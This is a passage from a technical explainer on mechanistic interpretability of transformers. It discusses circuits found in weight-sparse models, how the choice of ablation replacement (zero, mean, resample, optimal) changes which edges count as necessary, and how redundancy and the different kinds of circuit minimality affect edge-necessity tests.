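2. When `current` appears later, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. The name stored at `set()` or `""` acts as the matching key, and the head copies the type from there to the final token.

The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels, connected by 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues call their diagram a rough schematic and don't explain each channel separately. OpenAI says circuits of this kind are harder to explain completely, but partial explanations can still predict what the model will do.

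The prompts don't establish whether the model matches variable names, because Gao and colleagues used a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`. If the prompt contained no other variable of the opposite type, a head that attended to any recent `set()` or `""`, regardless of the name beside it, could also succeed. A prompt with both `current = set()` and `other = ""` would test this. A model that matches names should predict `.add` after `current` and `+=` after `other`. Gao and colleagues report no such test, nor any predicted errors comparable to those for brackets.

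| | Quotes | Nested lists | Variable types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main components | 2 neurons, 1 query-key pair, 1 value channel | 6 channels | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels |
| Edges to the rest of the network | 41 | 283, plus 1,217 for omitted parts | 100 |
| Edges in the explanation | 9 | 4 after simplification | not counted |
| Stated confidence in the mechanism | "confident" | "reasonably confident" | "believe" |

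The variable circuit's main components have about a third as many edges as those of the bracket circuit, but Gao and colleagues explain it less fully. The number of edges is therefore an imperfect guide to how hard a circuit is to understand.

### Handwork and selection

Each circuit took about one researcher-day. Gao and colleagues spent part of that time removing unnecessary nodes that pruning had left. They also checked their description of each node by replacing its activation with one from a different prompt. At a day per circuit, one researcher would need four working weeks to analyze one model's circuits for all 20 tasks, and probably longer, since the remaining circuits are likely to be harder.

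Gao and colleagues chose these three because they looked simple. The results therefore show that weight-sparse models can contain circuits that people understand, but not how often they do. The quote circuit has nine edges, whereas the average circuit had roughly 500 to 4,000, depending on the model, when they compared sparse models of different sizes. Those averages come from automatic pruning alone, while the quote circuit was also trimmed by hand for a day. To estimate how many circuits people can understand, a study would have to choose its tasks before looking at the circuits and report the failures.

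Anyone can try this on the larger model, because OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights used for the bracket and variable circuits in a form that runs on its own.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the manual work and task selection. Its method takes a random sample of nonzero MLP weights and finds where in the training text each one matters by setting it to zero and comparing the predictions. A language model then writes a short Python function meant to identify those places. To test the function, the method restores the weight only where the function returns true. The function passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It must also work on ten samples of new text.

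*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that about 15% of the sampled weights passed in a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture, both trained on short stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

One weight in the Python model matters mainly at the words `import` and `from`. One neuron responds to numbers, and its nine input weights are specialized partly by number length, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

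These descriptions are more representative than three chosen circuits, but much shallower. They describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The functions rarely depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracks a condition such as being inside an open string. The method would therefore have trouble describing a node like the write to channel 83, or the bracket average, which depends on the whole context.

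### Bracket matching in large pretrained models

Of the three tasks, researchers have closely studied only bracket counting in much larger dense models. Their findings suggest a less tidy mechanism, in which many components contribute and some make wrong answers more likely.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion weights on nested function calls such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs `)))`. All seven were perfect when the answer was one or two closing parentheses, but most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four. Dilution is an unlikely cause, because the prompts are short and the harder ones contain more open parentheses.

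For each attention head and MLP neuron, the researchers measured which of the four answers its output favoured at the last token. They counted a component as accurate at a depth if it favoured the right answer at least 70% of the time. Most components that met this threshold did so at only one depth. In CodeLlama-7b, a model trained on code, 27 of the 1,024 heads met it at one depth, 6 at two and 1 at all four. That head was right nearly 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. It attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

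Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In some models accuracy rose from 0% to about 100%, which is good evidence that those models already contained enough information to answer correctly. But the analysis covers only direct contributions to the final scores, so it doesn't show how those components determine the depth or which edges they depend on.

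One larger model has a more complete circuit. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, analysed Pythia-1B, a dense model trained on general text that includes code. They used Dyck strings with two or four types of bracket, so the model had to track the type of each open bracket as well as the depth. Of its 144 heads and MLPs, they assigned 26 to a circuit with five stages:

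1. The first layer encodes the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next layers update a record of the open brackets, known as a stack.
3. Later heads find the type of the bracket that has to close next.
4. An MLP in layer 11 helps convert that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The best evidence concerns the stack, the record of which brackets are open and in what order. Ji and colleagues fitted a set of directions in the residual stream that encode this information. When they removed these directions from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore uses the stack information, and the drop in accuracy is not just a result of removing part of the signal.

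The model's accuracy of about 60% understates how well it matches brackets, because another opening bracket was also legal at most scored positions. Opening brackets made up 77% of its errors. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first at 86% of positions.

The circuit is nevertheless far from the ideal construction, in which one head attends only to the latest unmatched opener. A head in layer 14 that helps find the required type gave that opener its highest attention weight in only about 18% of cases. The answer-related outputs of the last three MLPs also lower accuracy, since removing any one of them raised it by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

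Pythia-1B also has redundancy that single ablations can miss. At one point in training, zeroing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the logit difference by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the figures were much closer, at 1.56 and 1.33. The study treats whole heads and MLPs as nodes, so it does not test individual weights. It also covers only one model, and Ji and colleagues identified the circuit on artificial bracket strings, not on ordinary code.

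## Choosing what replaces a removed connection

An experimenter who ablates an edge has to replace its value with another, because the component at the other end still needs an input. The choice of replacement can determine whether the edge counts as necessary, even with the same model, prompts and loss threshold.

### A query that hardly changes

In the quote circuit, for example, the attention head's query is a positive constant, so it carries no information about the prompt. But the head multiplies the query by the key at each earlier token, so setting the query to zero would make all the products zero.

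In the earlier example, the product is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. Suppose that only the opening mark has anything for the head to copy. If the head gave that mark all its attention, it would add 4 to the logit difference, Δ.

| Query | Product at the opening mark | Attention on it | Δ | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 8 | 99% | 3.97 | 0.02 |
| mean | 8 | 99% | 3.97 | 0.02 |
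| resampled from another string | 8 | 99% | 3.97 | 0.02 |
| zero | 0 | 5% | 0.19 | 0.60 |

With a loss threshold of 0.15, the connection from the query to the attention scores is necessary under zero ablation but not under the other two ablation methods.

Gao and colleagues found that fixing the trained model's query at one value across the pretraining data raised the loss by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times as much. Both figures are small because they average over all tokens, few of which close a string. The query can't be perfectly constant, because fixing it would then have left the loss unchanged.

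So the head hardly depends on variation in the query, but it works only if the query is positive. A search based on mean ablation could drop the query from the circuit with almost no effect on performance. If someone then rebuilt the circuit from its listed parts, without the averages, the head would spread its attention evenly.

### What each replacement leaves in

Consider a hypothetical channel whose value is 5 inside a double-quoted string, 3 inside a single-quoted one and 0 elsewhere. A tenth of the training tokens lie inside strings, half of them in each kind. On a double-quoted prompt, ablating the channel could mean supplying any of four values:

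| Replacement | Value | What the value indicates | What the circuit has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | no open string | that a string is open, and its type |
| mean over training text | 0.4 | almost the same | that a string is open, and its type |
| mean over the task's prompts | 4 | an open string of unclear type | the type |
| resample from the paired prompt | 3 | an open single-quoted string | enough evidence of the right type to outweigh the wrong one |

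**Zero ablation** removes a connection's whole contribution, including the part that is the same on every prompt, so the circuit has to produce the whole behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend it for finding an indirect-object circuit that includes whatever makes the model predict a name at all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is arbitrary, because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. This objection is weaker for weight-sparse models, in which three quarters of the values at each node location are already zero, but it still applies to a node like the query, whose value is normally positive.

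**Mean ablation** replaces an activation with its average over a reference dataset. This removes information that varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, so the effect depends on which dataset is used. Gao and colleagues averaged over the pretraining data. Wang and colleagues averaged each token position separately, over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. Those averages preserved the information that a name should come next, so their circuit only had to determine which name.

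**Resample ablation** supplies a value that the model produces on another prompt, called the donor, but that value may carry false information. As *MIB* points out, the choice of donor largely defines the task. If the donor contains a random name in place of the original one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random one. The experimenter also has to decide whether all removed parts share a donor. Separate donors make the test harder because they break up combinations of signals that normally occur together.

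Even in a compiled model, the correct circuit depends on what replaces a removed connection. In the Tracr model that computes the proportion of x's, the only useful information one edge carries is the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling preserves them, while zero ablation removes them. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with resample ablation, which is why ACDC seemed to do poorly. When Miller and colleagues counted only the edges that matter under resampling, ACDC and edge-based versions of two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in the one that reverses lists.

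### Nodes, edges and positions

Ablating an edge changes the input of only one component, rather than every component that receives the source node's output. In a weight-sparse model, an edge with weight *w* adds *wx* to its target, where *x* is the signal, so deleting the weight is zero ablation. For mean ablation, the experimenter deletes the weight and adds *w* times the average of *x* to the target's bias.

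A circuit can do well in a node test and fail an edge test, because the node test keeps every connection that leaves a surviving node. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the difference under zero ablation in models with at least 410 million parameters. Circuits kept 35–90% accuracy when all connections from the selected components stayed on, but at most 0.5% when only the selected edges stayed on. A claim about edges therefore needs an edge test. Researchers can also ablate whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

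A circuit may also specify token positions. Closing a quote requires the type signal at the opening mark and the head's output at the last token. Gao and colleagues gave each node one mask setting for the whole prompt, so they didn't test whether the node matters only at those positions. Wang and colleagues made a more specific claim by keeping each head only at the positions where they thought it was needed.

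### How much the score can change

Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace nodes, edges or paths
- what to replace them with
- at which positions
- whether to corrupt a normal run or restore normal signals to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

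They then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit. The original study mean-ablated nodes at specific positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Replacing edges instead of nodes gave higher scores, with a median well over 100% at specific positions. Resampling from the same kind of prompt gave lower scores than using the mean, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring positions also lowered the score.

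The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. Miller and colleagues found large differences of this kind in real data, where some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. A single average can therefore hide a circuit that far exceeds the model's result on some prompts and does badly on others.

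No single replacement is always the strictest test of a circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the proposed circuit and found that 33% of predictions survived zero ablation but only 3% survived resampling. Zero ablation can make a circuit look better than it is because it also removes the effect of components that oppose the right answer. If a circuit adds 2 to the logit difference, outside helpers add 1.5 and outside opponents subtract 2, the intact model scores 1.5, while the circuit alone scores 2. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* likewise found, in its replication of Gao and colleagues' work, that zero ablation usually gives much smaller circuits than mean ablation. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that zero ablation of edges reduced accuracy almost to nothing in the larger models, while circuits kept 14–68% accuracy under mean ablation.

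The choice of replacement seems to matter most when the experimenter replaces much of the network at once. Senthil Kumar found circuits by patching from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them with mean ablation. When completing Python documentation, circuits in two models had 0% accuracy, while one in a third model had 92%. In unmodified models, circuits that withstood other replacements generally kept most of their edges.

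By contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by how well they serve as backups. The ranking was stable under zero, mean and resample ablation, and under random noise with the same mean and spread as the original signal.

### Averages or corrupted prompts

Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation because it gives more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts. In their `set_or_string` task, patching misses the copying of the variable name because the name is the same in both prompts. In early experiments, patching made good scores much easier to reach, but the circuits looked unsatisfying on inspection. This is a strong objection to closely matched pairs, but not to resampling in general, since the donor prompt can have a different variable name.

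Haider and colleagues argue for taking the replacements from corrupted prompts, because zero and mean ablation put the network in unusual states, where a search over masks may find parts whose errors happen to compensate for one another. The resulting circuit would be a new solution to the task instead of the one the model normally uses. Corrupted prompts make this harder because they supply evidence for the wrong answer. For a sentence about a war that began in 1950, they take the replacements from the same sentence with the year changed to 1901. To succeed, the circuit has to keep the parts that distinguish the two years.

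Backup components are another reason to distrust averages. Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a stricter test based on resampling, gives an example. A model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 if M2 outputs zero. If M2's average output is also zero, both zero and mean ablation activate the backup, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling gives the model a wrong signal from M2 without activating the backup, so performance falls.

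Gao and colleagues reply that unusual activations should hurt a circuit more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. They also check that the model fails when they ablate the circuit, but that check wouldn't expose the missing module in Redwood's example. A circuit of M1 and M3 works when M2 is zero, and the model fails without the circuit because it has lost M1. The circuit therefore passes both tests even though it omits M2, which the model normally uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits performed much worse with random values from the training distribution than with the mean.

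Resampling can also produce false positives. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes wrong explanations that pass because the replacements improve some answers and worsen others, leaving the average unchanged. Results for individual prompts would reveal these opposite changes.

### Optimal ablation

A replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that the model needs, and it can insert misleading information, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call spoofing. They try to measure only the deletion by choosing the constant that does the least harm:

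*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*; *a*), *M*(*x*)).

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's output on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*; *a*) is its output when the component is fixed at *a*, and the loss *L* measures the difference between the two outputs. Gradient descent finds *a*\*, usually starting from the mean. For the constant query, *a*\* would be close to the query's normal value.

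No replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might equal, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

Optimal ablation is therefore a strict test of necessity. If replacing an edge's value with the best constant pushes the loss over the threshold, then replacing it with zero, the mean or an independently drawn value would too. This doesn't hold for paired prompts, because their replacements depend on the original prompt and may contain information about it. The result also depends on gradient descent having found the best constant. Optimal ablation is a lenient test of sufficiency, since the fitted constants may help the circuit.

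In GPT-2 small, spoofing seems to cause most of the measured damage. For the median head or MLP on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the KL divergence from the full model was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 32% lower than with corrupted prompts.

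A replacement that does less damage doesn't necessarily help a search find better circuits. *MIB* used EAP with three replacements to find indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, then measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the model's, where 0 is best. Corrupted prompts scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. But the benchmark also used corrupted prompts to score the circuits, which favours circuits found that way. In a model with a known circuit, researchers could compare edges with it directly, without ablation. There the mean scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and corrupted prompts 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. This is one model and the differences are small, but the result doesn't support a general preference for corrupted prompts.

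### When the score favours the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ablation scores can pick the worse of two circuits. Of its 14 tasks, four have published circuits in pretrained language models and ten come from InterpBench, where the circuit is known. It compared only circuits of equal size, so neither could score worse just for having fewer parts.

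Geng and colleagues measured each circuit in two ways. They computed the usual score, the KL divergence from the intact model's output, on 100 validation prompts, with resample, mean or zero ablation outside the circuit. They also measured performance on 100 separate test prompts, always with resampling. In most tasks, performance meant the share of answers that matched the intact model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than a given one, it meant the share of valid answers. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the usual score favoured the one with worse test performance.

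They first made candidates without any search, by taking a known circuit and swapping between one component and 75% of its components for others. These are the shares of candidate pairs that the score misranked in the pretrained models:

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
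| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the Greater-Than task, choosing between circuits by their zero-ablation scores was no better than chance. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit did worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. But zero ablation wasn't always the least reliable method. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%.

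They then compared circuits that four search methods had found in the pretrained models, pairing only circuits found by the same method. Edge-SP, the only method new here, learns a mask over edges.

| Method | Misranked, resample | Average loss in performance | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
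| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The losses in the third column are small. Three donors for each of 100 prompts give 300 answers, so one percentage point is three answers, and some of these reversals may be noise. Changing the score didn't solve the problem. Under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and probability difference misranked 17.6%, close to the 18.0% for KL divergence.

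Geng and colleagues attribute such misrankings to what they call context distortion. The replacements change the inputs to the parts that remain, and one circuit may score better only because those inputs disrupt it less. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, with a performance gap of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside each circuit and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit first. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, restoring between 5% and 80% of the eligible groups of connections. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

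This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they caused the original error, because restored signals can also give a circuit information it wouldn't have computed. Since the procedure allows up to 50 attempts per pair, it would help to know how often it turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

The main limitation is that the performance measure uses resampling. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. Under resampling, both measurements use the same kind of replacement, so the misrankings must come from the different prompts or from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. Geng and colleagues also note that a circuit can give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism.

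### A procedure for choosing

1. **Measure how much the edge's signal varies across the task's prompts.** If it barely varies, mean ablation over those prompts and resampling from them will make the edge look unnecessary whatever its role, so test it with zero as well.
2. **Match the test to the claim.** Ablate edges for a claim about edges, and specific positions if the circuit names them.
3. **Choose the replacement from the question**, and report a second one that would expose its main weakness.

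| Question | Main replacement | Second replacement to report |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the whole behaviour, including what is the same on every prompt? | zero | mean over training text |
| What does the task need beyond the network's average activity? | mean over training text | random values from training text |
| What distinguishes the two prompts of a pair? | resample from the paired prompt | resample from a prompt that also differs in names and other details |
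| Does the task need any information from this edge? | optimal constant | resample from the paired prompt |

4. **Keep everything else the same for both replacements**, including the loss threshold and the test prompts, and report the spread across prompts as well as the average.
5. **Interpret any disagreement.** If an edge matters under zero but not under the mean, it probably supplies a constant, as the query does. If it matters under resampling but not with the best constant, the network responds to its signal but can perform the task without it, perhaps through a backup. If two circuits change places when the replacement changes, neither score alone is a good reason to prefer one of them.

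## Testing whether each edge is necessary

Gao and colleagues test necessity by removing a whole circuit at once, so their test shows only that the circuit's parts are necessary as a group. They ran it on circuits of many sizes, and removing a larger circuit did only slightly more damage.

Gao and colleagues report no experiment that deletes an individual edge, either in the main text of their paper or in its appendices on pruning, validation and the hand-analysed circuits. The closest they came was trimming three circuits by hand, removing nodes that had negligible effect. The remaining nodes therefore presumably had some effect, but the paper gives figures for only a few of them. OpenAI has released the weights and the pruned circuits, so other researchers can test individual edges themselves.

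### A head with two edges

A constructed model shows what such a test can and cannot detect. The model has one attention head, and its prompt contains an opening quotation mark and 20 other tokens. One edge feeds the head's key and gives the opening mark an attention score of 4, while every other token scores 0. Another edge feeds the head's value, which is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for every other token. The logit difference Δ in favour of the right answer is five times the size of the head's output.

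The opening mark receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 20), or 73.2%, of the attention. Δ must be at least 1.82 to keep the loss within a threshold of 0.15.

| Edge set to zero | Attention on the opening mark | Δ | Task loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.2% | 3.66 | 0.025 | passes |
| key | 4.8% | 0.24 | 0.58 | fails |
| value | 73.2% | 0 | 0.69 | fails |

Both edges are necessary. Deleting the value edge stops all information about the type of quote from reaching the output. Deleting the key edge makes that information 15 times weaker. Multiplying the logits by 15.4 then restores the original loss, and a factor of 7.7 is enough to pass. An experimenter who refits the scale of the logits after each deletion would therefore find the key edge unnecessary. It is better to fit the scale once, on the whole circuit, and hold it fixed.

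Now suppose the model has two identical heads whose outputs add up.

| Edges set to zero | Δ | Task loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.32 | 0.0007 | passes |
| one key edge | 3.90 | 0.020 | passes |
| one value edge | 3.66 | 0.025 | passes |
| both edges of one head | 3.66 | 0.025 | passes |
| both key edges | 0.48 | 0.48 | fails |
| the key edge of one head and the value edge of the other | 0.24 | 0.58 | fails |
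| both value edges | 0 | 0.69 | fails |

None of the four edges is necessary on its own, but the model fails when all four are deleted. Testing pairs reveals this redundancy, because the model also fails when one edge from each head is deleted. If there were three identical heads, deleting any pair would be harmless, and the model would fail only after losing an edge from each of the three. Testing single edges and pairs therefore does not guarantee that the edges that seem unnecessary can all be deleted together.

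### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A circuit with no unnecessary edges is usually called minimal, but Hadad and colleagues define four meanings of the word, from weakest to strongest. All four require the circuit to work, for example by keeping its task loss below a threshold.

Their example is a network that combines six parts with XOR, an operation on bits in which any bit combined with itself gives 0. From the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the parts compute:

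- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂
- *v*₆ = *x*₂ XOR *x*₂ = 0

The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, and so do *v*₄ and *v*₅, so the whole network outputs *x*₂. A circuit works if it also outputs *x*₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Condition on a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular part breaks it | all six parts |
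| Locally minimal | removing any one part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any part or group of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | *v*₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because *v*₆ does nothing. Hadad and colleagues use the first five parts to illustrate quasi-minimality, but that set is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five leaves a bit unpaired.

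The locally minimal example shows that a circuit can pass every single-edge test and still be three times larger than it needs to be. Removing *v*₂ from the set *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ leaves an unmatched *x*₁ and breaks the circuit, and removing *v*₃ also breaks it. But removing both leaves *v*₁, which gives the right answer alone.

A single pass of greedy removal does not guarantee local minimality, because a later removal can make a part that was kept earlier unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues guarantee it by repeating the pass until no more parts can be removed.

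Searching by bisection takes less compute. It starts with the edges in a fixed order, where the full list works and the empty list fails. If edges are removed one at a time from the end, at least one removal must turn a working list into a failing one. Repeatedly halving the interval finds such a removal, which proves that the removed edge is necessary to that working list but doesn't test whether the other edges are.

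| Search | Guarantee | Runs for 9 edges | Runs for 4,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| bisection | quasi-minimal | about 4 | about 12 |
| one greedy pass | reaches a quasi-minimal circuit on the way | 9 | 4,000 |
| repeated greedy passes | locally minimal | at most 45 | at most 8 million |
| every subset | subset-minimal and cardinally minimal | 512 | about 10¹²⁰⁴ |

Bisection comes from Adolfi and colleagues (2025), who introduced quasi-minimality in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They also proved that many stronger versions of the search are intractable and that some are hard even to approximate. A researcher with thousands of edges therefore can't expect a general method that always finds the smallest circuit.

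Testing edges one at a time is enough if adding edges never breaks a working circuit, a property called monotonicity. Suppose a monotone circuit still works after losing a group of edges. Restoring all but one of them can't break it, so it must also work with just that one removed. A locally minimal circuit is therefore also subset-minimal, and one greedy pass is enough to find one.

The XOR network isn't monotone, because adding *v*₂ to *v*₁ breaks it. Neither is a model in which some heads oppose the right answer, as in the indirect-object circuit. Researchers should therefore check for deletions that improve the score before relying on this shortcut.

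Wang and colleagues use a different definition of minimality, which allows for redundancy. For each node in the circuit, they look for a set of other nodes to remove first, so that removing the node then changes the score substantially. In the two-head model, every edge passes the equivalent test for edges. Deleting one edge of head A has little effect while head B works, but a large effect once head B has been removed.

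Wang and colleagues' criterion excludes edges that never matter but not backup edges. It suits a study meant to describe everything the model uses, whereas local minimality is suited to finding a compact circuit. However, removing an edge that meets Wang and colleagues' criterion may still have little effect on the intact model.

### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

Whether deleting an edge has an effect depends on how it combines with the other edges that feed the same node. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In an AND gate, the node needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes part of the total.

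There are also two ways to test an edge. An experimenter can start with the model running normally and remove the edge's signal, or start with a corrupted run, in which every edge carries the wrong signal, and restore the right one. For a gate with two inputs, where 1 means that an AND or OR gate is fully active and an ADDER gate has an output of 2 when both inputs are present, the results are:

| Gate | Intact output | One input removed | Corrupted output | One input restored |
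|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removal reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Restoration does the reverse. Either method reveals the inputs of an ADDER gate.

Greedy removal and learned masks tend to keep only part of an OR gate. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, a gradient score computed on the intact run misses both inputs, because neither has an effect while the other is present.

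Testing group necessity also misses some edges. Removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate, so the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every edge of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one edge of each AND gate. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one edge of each OR gate.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two gates that feed an adder. One gate needs both *A*₁ and *A*₂, and the other needs either *A*₃ or *A*₄. A small circuit that performs the task can omit *A*₄, while a small circuit whose removal disables the task can omit *A*₂. In this simple model, a circuit with both properties must include all four inputs, so requiring both is stricter than requiring either one.

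Chen and colleagues propose running two searches, one that removes edges and one that restores them, and comparing the results. Edges found only by the removal search belong to AND gates, edges found only by the restoration search belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. This avoids testing every combination. It works only if the two searches are equally sensitive, because otherwise an ADDER edge may fall below the cutoff in one search and look like part of an AND or OR gate. They use a separate score to detect this difference in sensitivity. In language models, they find that OR gates usually join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates join different functions that the task needs together.

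Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, and both searches can fail when gates feed into other gates. In the two-head model, each head acts roughly like an AND gate because it needs both its key and its value. Together, the two heads act like an OR gate if the test is whether the loss stays below 0.15. Removing any one of the four edges leaves the loss at 0.025 or less, while removing all four and restoring any one leaves it at 0.58 or more. At this threshold, neither search finds any of the edges, so an experimenter has to remove or restore them in pairs.

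The type of gate also depends on the measure. Deleting one value edge halves Δ from 7.32 to 3.66, so the heads look like an ADDER gate on the logit scale. The loss changes little because the model was nearly certain of the answer before the deletion. A study should report both measures, since a large change in Δ with little change in loss suggests that another deletion could cause a failure.

### Redundancy in trained models

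The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues contains duplicated computation. One attention layer writes the depth signal to channel 1249, and the next attention layer writes to the same channel. In that second layer, one head repeats essentially the same calculation, and another copies the earlier result.

Zeroing the later layer's write raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing it with a linear function of the earlier layer's write raised the loss by only 0.0007, an increase more than 80% smaller. This is consistent with the later layer mostly amplifying the signal.

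This duplication resembles an ADDER gate more than an OR gate. A deletion test would show that the later write has an effect, and the circuit may need that extra strength to reach its threshold for a nested list. Gao and colleagues measured the drop in performance on general Python text rather than on the bracket task, so these figures don't show whether the circuit would pass the bracket task without the rescaling that let them leave the layer out.

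In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that they could remove any one MLP after the first without seriously harming performance on the indirect-object task, but removing all 11 together made the model unable to do it. Single deletions alone would have made each of these MLPs look unnecessary. The result does not show whether the MLPs duplicate one another or each make a small contribution, a question they left for later work.

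Two identical heads are both active in the intact model, whereas a backup head changes what it does when another head is deleted. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by measuring the remaining head's contribution before and after the deletion. The contribution stays the same if the heads work in parallel, and rises if the remaining head is compensating for the deleted one.

A circuit can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give the best measurements of this gap in a small language model in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Unlike the models of Gao and colleagues, this one has sparse activations but dense weights.

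For each of 16 prompts, the researchers looked for a small set of neurons that preserved the probability of the model's next word. They also zeroed those neurons in the intact model and measured how much of the probability remained. These are some of the results:

| Next word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of the probability | Probability left after removing them | Neurons whose removal cuts it to 20% or less |
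|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 20% | 11 |
| mirror | 3 | 91% | more than 50 |
| read | 10 | 60% | more than 50 |
| table | 19 | 1% | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 1% | 3 |

The percentages are relative to the intact model. For "mirror", three neurons were enough to make the prediction, but they hardly seemed necessary. Removing even a set of 20 left 62.5% of the probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to redundant pathways. For "table", removing four neurons spoiled the prediction, but reproducing it took 19, as one would expect if several different contributions have to work together.

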